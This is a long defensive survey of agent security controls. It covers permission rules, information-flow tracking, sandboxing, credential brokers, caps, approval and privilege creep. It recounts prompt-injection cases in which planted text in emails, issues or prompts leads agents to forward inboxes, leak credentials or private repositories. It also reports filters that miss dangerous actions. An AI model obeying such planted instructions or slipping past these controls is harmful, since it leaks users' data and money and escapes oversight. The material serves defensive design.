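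### Progent: rules that can tighten but not loosen

Progent can handle that request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, control each call with rules about the tool's name and its inputs, and block any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In their example, Alice's email asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user on Slack:

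1. The first rules allow only a search for Alice's email.
2. After reading it, the agent needs to read other emails and post on Slack. The new rules would permit more than the old ones, so they require approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. Progent narrows the posting rule to that one recipient, without asking anyone.
4. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

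The planted text might also fool the model that writes the rules into proposing one that allows sending email. Progent therefore checks proposed rules with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. It applies them automatically only if they permit no calls that the current rules forbid. Any change that would permit more calls needs approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore show that the language model usually wrote good rules, even when no one checked the expansions. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes to the rules would have required approval.

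The guarantee depends on the user rejecting harmful expansions, but a user who has just accepted two reasonable ones may accept a third that came from an attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent controls only tool calls, so an attacker can still influence what the agent tells the user. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as text that persuades an agent to choose one seller's product over another's.

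### How the four designs compare

| Design | What it keeps track of | What it guarantees | What happens when no rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Which agents, tools and databases could have influenced a call | It stops every recorded path that matches a "deny" policy, unless a more specific policy allows it | It allows the call |
| ChainCaps | Where each piece of data may go | Combining data never adds a destination | It blocks tools that appear able to send data out |
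| CaMeL | The plan, and the source and readers of each value | Outside text can't add steps to the plan | Only planned steps run |
| Progent | The calls permitted at this point in the task | Permitted calls never increase without approval | It blocks the call |

Suppose the user carelessly asks the agent to email the salary summary to all staff. ChainCaps would block the email because of the salary file's list. SEAgent would also block it if the company had labelled the file-reading tool personal and highly sensitive, but the same policy would block an email to the finance director too. CaMeL would send the email, because the user asked for it, unless a policy limited who could read the salaries. Progent would probably send it too, because the task requires both reading the file and emailing all staff, and Progent's rules don't track what a message contains.

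CaMeL and Progent have an advantage against planted instructions because they start from the user's request. They can block a call that was never part of the task even if the source of the attack isn't labeled.

Readers can't rank the four designs by their published attack rates, because the researchers used different tasks and put different amounts of work into labels and rules. Researchers have also found gaps in earlier designs, so even a 0% attack rate may not hold against new attacks.

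### Which products include this protection?

As of late 2026, Microsoft and GitHub offer parts of this protection in widely used products, but mostly as experiments or previews. Neither company documents a product that tracks both untrusted text and confidential data and enforces limits on both by default.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES, which follows a research design by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), labels content as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or personally identifying. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker plants an instruction to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but marks everything that follows as private. Because the comment would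 be public, FIDES blocks it or asks a person to approve it.

FIDES is experimental, and developers have to switch it on. If they forget to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's results as trusted and public, so the protection fails without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default. Untrusted text also affects the rest of a run unless the developer removes it, which could lead to unnecessary approval requests.

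GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, became generally available in February 2026. Its enterprise features include hooks that a company can use to enforce policies, which the company must supply itself (GitHub, 2026). A separate built-in feature tracks data, but it is experimental and users must turn it on. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, this feature enforces policies for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server and doesn't yet support other servers.

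Microsoft also shows how such tracking can prevent a leak even when there is no attacker. In its example, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's message, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Only Alex may read anything the agent writes after reading both, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in on her message, the agent could send him the reply automatically.

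GitHub Agentic Workflows comes closest to protection by default. It runs coding agents on routine jobs such as sorting bug reports, and GitHub (2026) released it as a public preview in June. In public repositories, the service filters content by default before the agent sees it, leaving only merged code and content from trusted accounts, such as the project's owners, members and collaborators. GitHub does not apply this filter automatically in private repositories.

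This filter covers only what the agent reads. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the service tracks data from private repositories but does not yet stop it from leaving. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes an attack, disclosed by Noma Security researchers in July 2026, in which a single planted issue in a public repository made a workflow leak data from private ones. Enforcing the labels on private data could block such leaks. Until GitHub does so, a workflow that reads public issues is safer with a token that can't open any private repository.

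## What limits the damage when prevention fails?

Suppose the support agent is about to do something harmful, either because a ticket with planted instructions got past every check described so far or because the agent misread a request. The damage now depends on controls outside the model, each of which limits some harms but not others.

### Enforced and advisory guardrails

An enforced guardrail blocks an action whatever the model outputs, while an advisory one only guides the model or warns a person. The rule "Never refund more than $50" is advisory if it appears only in the agent's instructions, but enforced if the billing system rejects larger refunds. OpenAI recommends that companies never rely on an advisory check alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically.

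In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. These agents keep their security guidance in text files that the model reads, and text it reads later can override that guidance. They also have code that restricts file access, but it runs with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming messages, so an attacker who took over the message-handling code could bypass the restriction. A guardrail counts as enforced only if the agent cannot change or bypass it.

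Some filters, such as Claude Code's auto mode, use a second model to decide which actions to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the filter let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in the company's own work. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

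An attacker who keeps trying is also more likely to succeed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, but in 5% to 6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Filters are still worth having because they reduce the number of harmful actions that reach the next barrier, but a company that must never lose its live database needs a barrier that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

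### Isolated execution

Isolation confines the code an agent runs to a restricted environment, such as a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic uses three versions:

- Claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a container whose files last for one session.
- Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox on the developer's machine, where the operating system lets it write only in the working folder and blocks network access by default.
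- Claude Cowork, which is for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can see only the folders the user selects.

Cowork has the stronger isolation of the two that run on the user's machine because many of its users can't judge whether a command is dangerous.

Isolation protects the rest of the machine but not what the agent has been given to work on, so a Cowork agent could still ruin every file in a selected folder. Users can reduce this risk by making the folder read-only or forbidding deletion. Isolation also doesn't protect connected systems. A support agent in a perfect sandbox can still issue false refunds because the billing system is outside the sandbox and accepts the agent's requests.

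A sealed environment also hides the agent from the company's own security software, which can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards but concedes that these don't replace live monitoring, so a company may take longer to notice a problem inside the sandbox.

### Limits on network destinations

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access. An agent with an open network connection can send out any file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then open a connection.

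In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested what happens without these limits by emailing a colleague a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt was written to look like routine work, but one step told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so this is not a general success rate. The filters had little to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped this attack, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

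The usual network control is an allowlist, which names the domains an agent may contact. Anthropic regarded its list as a filter on destinations until the Cowork leak described earlier, in which the agent uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own approved domain. Anthropic now says that approving a domain gives the agent access to every function available there. It fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts requests to that domain only if they carry the session's own token.

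Network limits restrict where an agent can send data, but they don't stop leaks through approved services. A support agent, for example, has to post ticket replies, and a list of approved domains can't block a reply containing the wrong customer's record without also blocking legitimate replies.

### Credentials kept outside the agent

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal* that an agent that holds a key can both use it and reveal it. They propose a broker, a separate program that holds the key and carries out a narrow set of actions for the agent. They have built a prototype and planned an evaluation.

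*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for healthcare. A small program runs beside each agent and adds the credentials to its requests. It also limits the rate, size and destination of those requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through this program, but can't copy the credentials and use them elsewhere.

A broker can also check what a request does. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy holds the credential for the user's code repository. The proxy confirms that the agent is sending changes only to the agreed branch before it attaches the credential.

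In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested the broker sold by their employer, Corvic AI. From inside the sandbox, they looked for the credential in places such as environment variables and files, and checked whether the broker would send it to the wrong website. All 16 checks passed. The test was small and did not cover redirects or a malicious destination, so it shows only that the broker works as designed in ordinary conditions.

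Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the broker, on a scale up to 25. Their rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but their rating for an over-privileged connector fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements. The second rating fell less because an agent can still delete records through the broker if the key allows it, even though the agent never sees the key.

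### How credentials undid the isolation in AWS AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a cloud service from AWS for building and running agents. Its Code Interpreter gives each agent an isolated place to run code. A customer can attach an "execution role", which gives the code temporary credentials for other AWS services.

In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust disclosed two flaws in the Python software kit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an attacker could use them to run commands inside the isolated environment. The commands could not break out, but they could read the credentials for its AWS role, so the attacker could do anything the role allowed in the customer's other AWS services.

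The attack needed a vulnerable version of the kit, a way for the attacker to influence the names of the software packages it installed, and an attached role. The role determined how much the attacker gained. Suppose a company uses Code Interpreter only to calculate totals from a spreadsheet. With no role attached, the attacker gets a sealed environment and the spreadsheet, but if an attached role can read all the company's stored files, the attacker gets those too. BeyondTrust warned that this activity could look legitimate in AWS's logs.

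AWS released a first fix in April, according to Smith's *A Package Name Was All It Took* (2026). Sergio Garcia, the BeyondTrust researcher who found the flaw, then bypassed the fix, and AWS released a second one in July. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) advised customers who couldn't install the first update to allow only a fixed list of packages. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) tells customers to upgrade to version 1.18.1 or later, or else keep untrusted and model-generated input out of the function that installs packages.

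These measures close the two known flaws. BeyondTrust also advises attaching no role where the code doesn't need AWS and giving any necessary role as few permissions as possible, which limits the harm from the next flaw.

### Rules enforced by the affected system

OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, if a billing system handles every refund, a refund limit set there applies whether the request comes from the agent, a script the agent wrote or someone who stole the agent's token. A limit set in the agent's own software covers only requests that pass through that software.

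AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) describes Policy, a feature that runs outside the agent's code and blocks unauthorised actions. Rewriting that code would not remove the block, but Policy can't check requests that reach a system by another route.

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines several barriers. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent works in a container behind a firewall, with its access tokens held elsewhere. It can read from GitHub but can only propose changes. After the agent has finished, ordinary software checks its proposals:

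1. It rejects any kind of change that the workflow's author did not allow.
2. It limits the number of changes, for example to three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run.
3. It removes secrets and unwanted content, such as links.

A manipulated agent can still submit three misleading pull requests, and a tired maintainer might accept one. The GitLost attack described earlier also extracted private data from such a workflow. A check for passwords and links can't detect every confidential sentence.

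Like the delegation tokens described earlier, a limit in the billing system can't show whether a refund within it is deserved.

### Caps on amount and rate

A cap on each refund, combined with a cap on the number per hour, puts a ceiling on the total loss. If *c* is the largest permitted refund, *r* the number permitted per hour and *t* the number of hours until the refunds stop, then

loss ≤ *c* × *r* × *t*

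Suppose the billing system limits the support agent to $50 per refund and 10 refunds an hour. If the company takes 48 hours to find and stop a fault, it loses at most $50 × 10 × 48 = $24,000. Stopping the fault within two hours reduces the maximum loss to $1,000.

The possible loss depends on how the billing system applies the hourly limit. It must cover all the company's support agents together, because ten agents with separate limits could lose ten times as much. It must also apply to any 60-minute period. If the counter resets on the hour, a two-hour fault that starts at half past can use three hourly allowances, or $1,500.

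Lower caps also delay refunds to honest customers. Someone owed $80 has to wait for a member of staff, and after a billing error 200 customers might need refunds in the same hour. Finding faults sooner reduces the possible loss without delaying refunds.

Similar limits can control the cost of running the agents. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a repost of an AWS announcement, describes caps on the number of requests, the amount of text the model processes and the time connections stay open. AWS also previewed dollar limits on model spending in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. These limits stop an agent stuck in an expensive loop, but they would not have saved PocketOS's database, because a single request deleted it.

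#### Why no such sum bounds a data leak

Suppose the records system likewise releases no more than 10 customer records an hour:

| Fault stopped after | Refunds paid | Loss from refunds | Records disclosed | Loss from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | At most 20 | At most $1,000 | At most 20 | No fixed limit |
| 48 hours | At most 480 | At most $24,000 | At most 480 | No fixed limit |

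The rate limit caps the number of records, but no system can cap the harm from each one. One record might contain only a name and a postcode, while another might contain a password to a system the agent could never reach, like the passwords the Drift attacker searched for.

The harm can also keep growing after the leak has stopped, because the recipient can copy or sell the data. A company may budget for an average cost per record, but one record can cost far more than the average. Limiting message size doesn't solve the problem either, because even a short message can contain a password.

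For confidential data, the company has to limit what the agent can read, for example by restricting the records tool to the customer who opened the ticket. Deleting old passwords from support tickets also helps, because it removes some of the most damaging material before a leak.

### Backups and reversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's actions into those that change nothing outside the agent, those that another action can exactly reverse, and those that are irreversible or impractical to reverse. Reading a record falls in the first group, so this scheme treats it as never needing to be undone, even though a read can be the first step of a leak. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore explicitly accounts for disclosure when classifying actions by reversibility.

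The support agent's actions differ in how much a company can repair:

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Close a ticket | Reopen it | A delay for the customer |
| Change a customer's email address | Restore the old address from a log or backup | An account that an attacker has already taken over |
| Issue a false refund | Ask for the money back | Money the customer refuses to return |
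| Send a record to the wrong person | Nobody can reliably undo this | The disclosure |

Besides knowing whether an action has an inverse, a company needs to know who has the authority to restore the old state, what that would cost and how long it will remain possible. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Can You Undo It?* points out that these labels give none of this information. Under the protocol, clients also should not trust labels from an untrusted server.

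Backups limit the harm from deletion if the agent's credentials can't delete the backups too. Restoring last midnight's copy at three in the afternoon still discards 15 hours of legitimate work. Backups also expire, so a company that keeps them for 30 days can't use them to repair a record that an agent corrupted 40 days ago.

Researchers are building software that undoes an agent's actions automatically. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) records every tool call and, after an error, looks for an action that compensates for each one. If it finds none, it assumes the tool had no side effects. That assumption is unsafe for a tool that sends email, which has no compensating action because nobody can unsend the message. *POLAR* (2026) works out how to undo an action before it runs, and rejects the action if it is not reversible enough.

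Recovery can itself cause harm. If the billing system pays a refund but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again may pay the customer twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends treating the result as uncertain until the service supplies evidence of what happened. Services often recognise a repeated request by its identifier, but an agent restored from an earlier state may write a slightly different request that the service treats as new.

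There is little evidence on how well these measures work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory and state, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back changes. None reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it required. A company should test its own recovery process before treating an action as reversible.

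### Human approval and the 93% figure

Requiring a person to approve an action is also an enforced barrier, provided the agent can't give the approval itself. However, people may approve requests without reading them.

The usual evidence is Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states the figure without a sample size or method, and *How we contain Claude across products* attributes it to the company's telemetry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

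These figures show that people rarely refuse, but that doesn't mean they are careless, because most prompts are probably harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all prompts. To judge human review, we need to know what share of dangerous prompts people refuse.

In Anthropic's study of paid testers, described earlier, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is better evidence of approval fatigue than the 93% figure. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have helped little, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

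The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have paid less attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. If prompts appear too often, users remove them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

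A company can require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or that affect outsiders. Kenney and colleagues' list includes transfers, deletions, publication, privilege changes and bulk exports. The support agent could close tickets without approval but would need it to change a customer's email address. An attacker can try to stay below any approval threshold, for example by making many small refunds, so the company still needs a cap on the total.

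OpenAI says reviewers should see what an action will do, which resource it affects and where anything will go. For example, a reviewer who sees only "Allow the agent to update a record?" has little reason to stop an update that would send a customer's password resets to a new address, and wouldn't know that the request came in a ticket from an unknown sender.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to a meaningful proposal, though they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Anthropic's study of testers did not compare different kinds of prompt, so it doesn't show how much clearer wording would help.

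### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

Once a company discovers a fault, it has to stop the agent's work and withdraw the agent's authority. OpenAI treats these as separate operations because doing one does not accomplish the other.

Suppose staff notice false refunds and shut down the main support agent. The billing sub-agent may still hold a valid token and keep issuing false refunds. If staff revoke the token first, new requests fail, but the records system may continue a large export it has already accepted.

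A credential broker makes this easier because staff can stop it from issuing new tokens. But tokens it has already issued stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them. If the sub-agent's token stays valid for another hour, the caps above would still allow $500 in refunds during that time.

Giving each agent its own credentials lets staff stop it without disrupting other work. Cowork's virtual machine, for instance, gets its own token for each session, and Anthropic can revoke that token without revoking the user's. If an agent shares an employee's login, the company has to lock out the employee to stop the agent, and staff may hesitate to do that before they know what is wrong.

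OpenAI's incident plan has four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. For the support agent, a company could apply them as follows:

1. Stop the agent, its sub-agents and any jobs they have started.
2. Revoke their tokens, disable the refund tool and check whether any data has left the company.
3. Restore changed records and try to recover the money.
4. Fix the rule or permission that allowed the refunds, then test the fix.

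OpenAI recommends limiting automated responses to narrow, pre-approved actions, such as disabling one tool, and leaving ambiguous cases to people. It also recommends running drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including drills with a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. A company can time such a drill from the first alert to the last request that a connected system accepts. Adding that time to the delay before anyone notices a fault gives a realistic value for *t* in the refund calculation.

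## How can an agent's permissions be kept from growing over years of operation?

Suppose the support agent's permissions match its job exactly on the day it starts. Three years later the company has replaced its billing system, the support manager has left, and nobody remembers why the agent can export the whole customer database. This is privilege creep, the build-up of permissions that stay usable after they are no longer needed. It can happen without an attacker, and each step may have been reasonable at the time.

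### How permissions outlive their purpose

The simplest cause of permission growth is a grant with no end date. For example, a company lets an agent export records for a two-week data migration, and the agent keeps that right afterwards because nothing breaks if nobody removes it. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory and state, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them as circumstances change. Only 72 of the 435 works it reviewed dealt with authority, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information.

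An agent's permissions can also grow without anyone changing the grant. After a company approves a connection to an MCP server, the server's owner can add tools or change what an existing tool does while keeping its name. One remedy in the survey ties each approval to a signed version of the tool's definition, so the approval lapses when the definition changes.

Users can add permissions of their own by choosing "always allow" when a prompt interrupts their work, as many Claude Code users do. The rules this creates are often stored in the agent's own settings, where a review of the company's identity system won't find them.

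An agent's memory can carry consent from one task into another. A note that "the manager approved refunds above $100" may have been true for one customer, but the agent could retrieve it months later and treat it as a general rule. The survey *Always-On Agents* cites an audit of 2,050 memory entries, 96% of which the system had created silently, without the user's authorisation. Correcting such a note may not help, since in another study the survey cites, agents violated a user's earlier correction most of the time, even when they recalled it. The company therefore has to withdraw the permission in the system that enforces it, not just tell the agent.

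The person who knows why a permission exists may also leave. An agent with a service account keeps running, because its access doesn't depend on that person's login. The agent may also have passed some of its authority to sub-agents that nobody else knows about. One protocol in the survey makes a sub-agent's authority expire within a fixed time after its parent stops signalling that it is still running.

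Even when someone withdraws access, some systems don't apply the change immediately. They may keep a cached copy of the old token or finish requests they had already accepted. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft Copilot kept returning cached content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The cached content included keys and tokens, which could give access to other systems until someone replaced them.

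Wang and colleagues classified 695 incidents from two public databases. In 44 of them (6.3%), authority delegated for one purpose extended into other activities. The agent led the work in 28 of these cases, and a person took part in each of the agent's contributions in the other 16.

The 44 cases include more than the slow build-up of permissions. One is the disputed Kiro incident at Amazon, included on the account that the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which is closer to borrowed authority. The count is also a poor guide to how common creep is, because an unused permission doesn't cause an incident unless someone misuses it. The search also missed some cases. When the researchers checked 280 of the records they had left out, they found 23 that belonged in the study.

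### How much authority goes unused?

Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of several cloud services in which identities (the accounts of people and programs) used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Both figures predate the wide use of agents, and neither directly measures how permissions grow over time.

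The 1% figure comes from a Microsoft blog post (2023) summarising the company's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023). The report draws on more than 500 risk assessments covering Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. Accounts for programs outnumbered accounts for people by ten to one, and over 80% of the program accounts were inactive.

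Microsoft had a commercial interest in these results, since it sold a product that found and removed unused permissions, and the report ends by offering a trial. The report doesn't explain how the average was calculated. The percentage also depends heavily on how many permissions exist. More than half of the identities were "super admins" with access to everything, and the clouds had over 40,000 permissions in total, so even an administrator who used 400 different permissions would count as using about 1%.

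The next edition, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024), put the share at 2% of 51,000 permissions, half of them high-risk. The change from 1% to 2% could reflect different customers or a different calculation. The growth in the total is better evidence of creep. It was 22% higher than in 2022, or roughly 9,000 new permissions in a year. An account with access to everything would have gained all of them without anyone deciding to grant them.

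The GitHub figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers examined 447,238 workflows, which are automated jobs that build, test or publish code, in 213,854 repositories. They found that 99.8% of the workflows could both read and write to the repository, and they argue that most only need to read the code. GitHub gave every workflow write access by default at the time, so the figure largely shows how few developers had changed that setting.

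GitHub has since let developers set permissions for each job. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) examined 12,915 jobs in 500 workflows from popular repositories and found that 46.3% had excess permissions. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a fall from 99.8%.

Much of the remaining excess exists because every step in a job gets all of the job's permissions. In one example, a step that lists changed files only needs to read pull requests, but it can also approve them because the job has write access for a later step that posts comments. Attackers compromised that file-listing component in March 2025 and exposed credentials in an estimated 23,000 repositories. Granite, which gives each step only the access it needs, removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it and increased each step's running time by an average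 of 7.9%.

GitHub's own token for a job stops working when the job ends, so a job can have too much access even though its permissions don't build up over time. An agent's unused permissions can be ones it never needed, which call for a narrower grant, or ones it has finished with, which call for an end date. A single figure for unused permissions doesn't show how many of each kind a company has.

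### CreepScope: counting permissions that have outlived their use

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to separate the two. They divide a task into steps and, at each step, count the permissions the agent could use but doesn't need at that moment. Adding up these counts gives the score for the task:

score = Σ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

Here Aₜ is the set of permissions the agent can reach at step *t*, Pₜ is the set it needs for that step, and the bars denote the number of permissions in Aₜ but not in Pₜ.

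Suppose an agent has to read a file, change a setting and then send a message. Each step needs one permission. The table shows how many unneeded permissions the agent holds at each step under three policies:

| Step | All three granted at the start | Granted on demand and kept | Leased for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Change the setting | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Send the message | 2 | 2 | 0 |
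| **Score** | **6** | **3** | **0** |

Under the first policy, the agent holds all three permissions at every step but needs only one. Under the second, it still has permission to read when it changes the setting, and it still has permission to read and to change the setting when it sends the message. A lease ends with its step, so permissions don't build up.

To isolate creep, Yu and colleagues count only the permissions an agent still holds after their last use. The total is 3 under each of the first two policies, with one such permission at the second step and two at the third. Granting permissions on demand removed the early access but did not reduce creep. An agent that requests each scope only when it needs it, as MCP recommends, therefore still needs a way to give scopes back.

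#### The replay of 12 workflows

The researchers then applied four policies to 12 invented workflows for storage, communication and cloud operations. They ran each combination with and without an attack, which made 96 runs. The averages for the runs without an attack were:

| Policy | Score | Part of the score due to creep | Permissions left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
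| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| On demand and kept | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Leased for one step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing an agent's access from full to only what the task needs lowered the score by more than three-quarters but had no effect on permission creep. Excessive access and permission creep therefore need different remedies.

These results provide little evidence about real agents, because no model took part and the numbers follow from the design. Each workflow has four to seven steps, and each step needs one new permission. For a workflow of *n* steps, granting every permission at the start scores *n*(*n* − 1), and granting each one on demand scores half that. The averages over the four lengths are 26 and 13, exactly as in the table, so the replay confirms that the software counts correctly.

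The result of zero for leases is also guaranteed, because the researchers wrote an answer key, or oracle, listing what each step needs and used it both to issue the leases and to score them. A real system would have to predict those needs, and Noyan's classifier often got them wrong even for whole tasks.

#### The test with a model

In a separate test, Qwen2 7B, a small open model, ran one simulated email task 24 times. It had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In half of the runs, a fake delivery receipt arrived after the agent sent the reply, with an instruction to send a second message to an outsider.

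The model tried to obey in all 12 of those runs. The agent sent the second message in all nine runs where it still had permission, and in none of the three where its lease had ended. After the refusal, the agent still archived the original message, and it completed the required steps in all 24 runs.

This shows that an expired permission can stop an attack that fools the model, but not how often leases would help. The three runs for each combination followed identical sequences, so they amount to one observation. The attack also came after the only legitimate send, which favored the lease. The software checked the permission's name but not the message's recipient, so a lease would probably not have stopped an attacker who redirected the approved reply while the permission was still valid.

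CreepScope's steps last seconds, but an agent in a company can keep unneeded permissions for years. Yu and colleagues also define a version of the score that multiplies each unneeded permission by its importance and by how long the agent holds it. The support agent needed export rights for two weeks and kept them for three years, so this version would count them as excess for 154 of 156 weeks. A company could calculate this from its own records if it knows when the agent stopped needing the permission.

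### Elastic least privilege

Leasing every permission separately would be impractical if a person had to approve each lease. In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed a system that issues most leases automatically and makes large or risky ones progressively more expensive. They call it elastic least privilege because authority stretches for a task and then returns to its resting size. It has five parts:

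- **Baseline:** the few permissions the agent always has.
- **Envelope:** the most it can obtain unless its owner changes the policy.
- **Ceiling:** actions and combinations that the company's security staff forbid at any price.
- **Leases:** time limits on everything above the baseline. In the researchers' example, an agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20.
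- **Budget:** a store of units that the agent spends for every minute it holds extra authority. The budget refills slowly, and if it reaches zero the agent loses everything above its baseline.

The price per minute depends first on what a permission can do. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The system then multiplies the total by a factor that rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. For Meta's Rule of Two, it counts how many of the three properties the session has gathered: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If φ is the share of the three, the multiplier is 1/(1 − φ):

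| Properties gathered | φ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| Three | 1 | None, because the system refuses the request |

A session keeps its properties even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced them, because whatever the agent has read is still in its context. The agent therefore can't read private data, give up permission to read it, and then ask for permission to publish.

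#### A build fix and an attack

Parkinson and colleagues simulated a coding agent with a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. The agent's baseline permissions let it read public bug reports, so every session starts with untrusted input. Reading a public repository's code therefore uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access brings in a second property and raises the rate to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

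To fix a broken build, the simulated agent first reads the code, then asks for write access once it knows what to change, and gives up both read and write access when it finishes. It holds write access for six minutes and uses 93 units in total. Asking for both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units.

In the second case, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests private repositories one at a time, and each request uses more of the budget than the last. It gains access to eight, but a ninth would exceed the budget, and the ceiling prevents it from publishing. The owner receives one question covering 22 repositories, which looks odd for an agent assigned to summarise bug reports. Soon afterwards the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight.

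It had held each of them for 11 to 18 minutes, so the budget limited the reading but didn't prevent it. The ceiling prevented the leak, but only because someone had correctly labelled the private repositories as sensitive and public writing as an external channel.

#### What remains untested

Elastic least privilege is a proposal that Parkinson and colleagues have not tested with a working agent, and they chose the numbers to illustrate it. Its guarantees depend on the agent being able to act only through the system that issues the leases. They would not cover a forgotten token on a developer's machine, like the one at PocketOS.

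The agent's planner also receives the prices, which should encourage it to choose less powerful tools and release permissions it no longer needs. It is not known whether models would respond this way, and the earlier results with privilege labels are only modestly encouraging.

The budget is better at stopping an agent from gaining a lot of access at once than from keeping access over time. With the example's figures, an agent that renewed its lease on one private repository every hour would use about 3.25 units a minute, less than the 5 it regains, so it could keep that access indefinitely.

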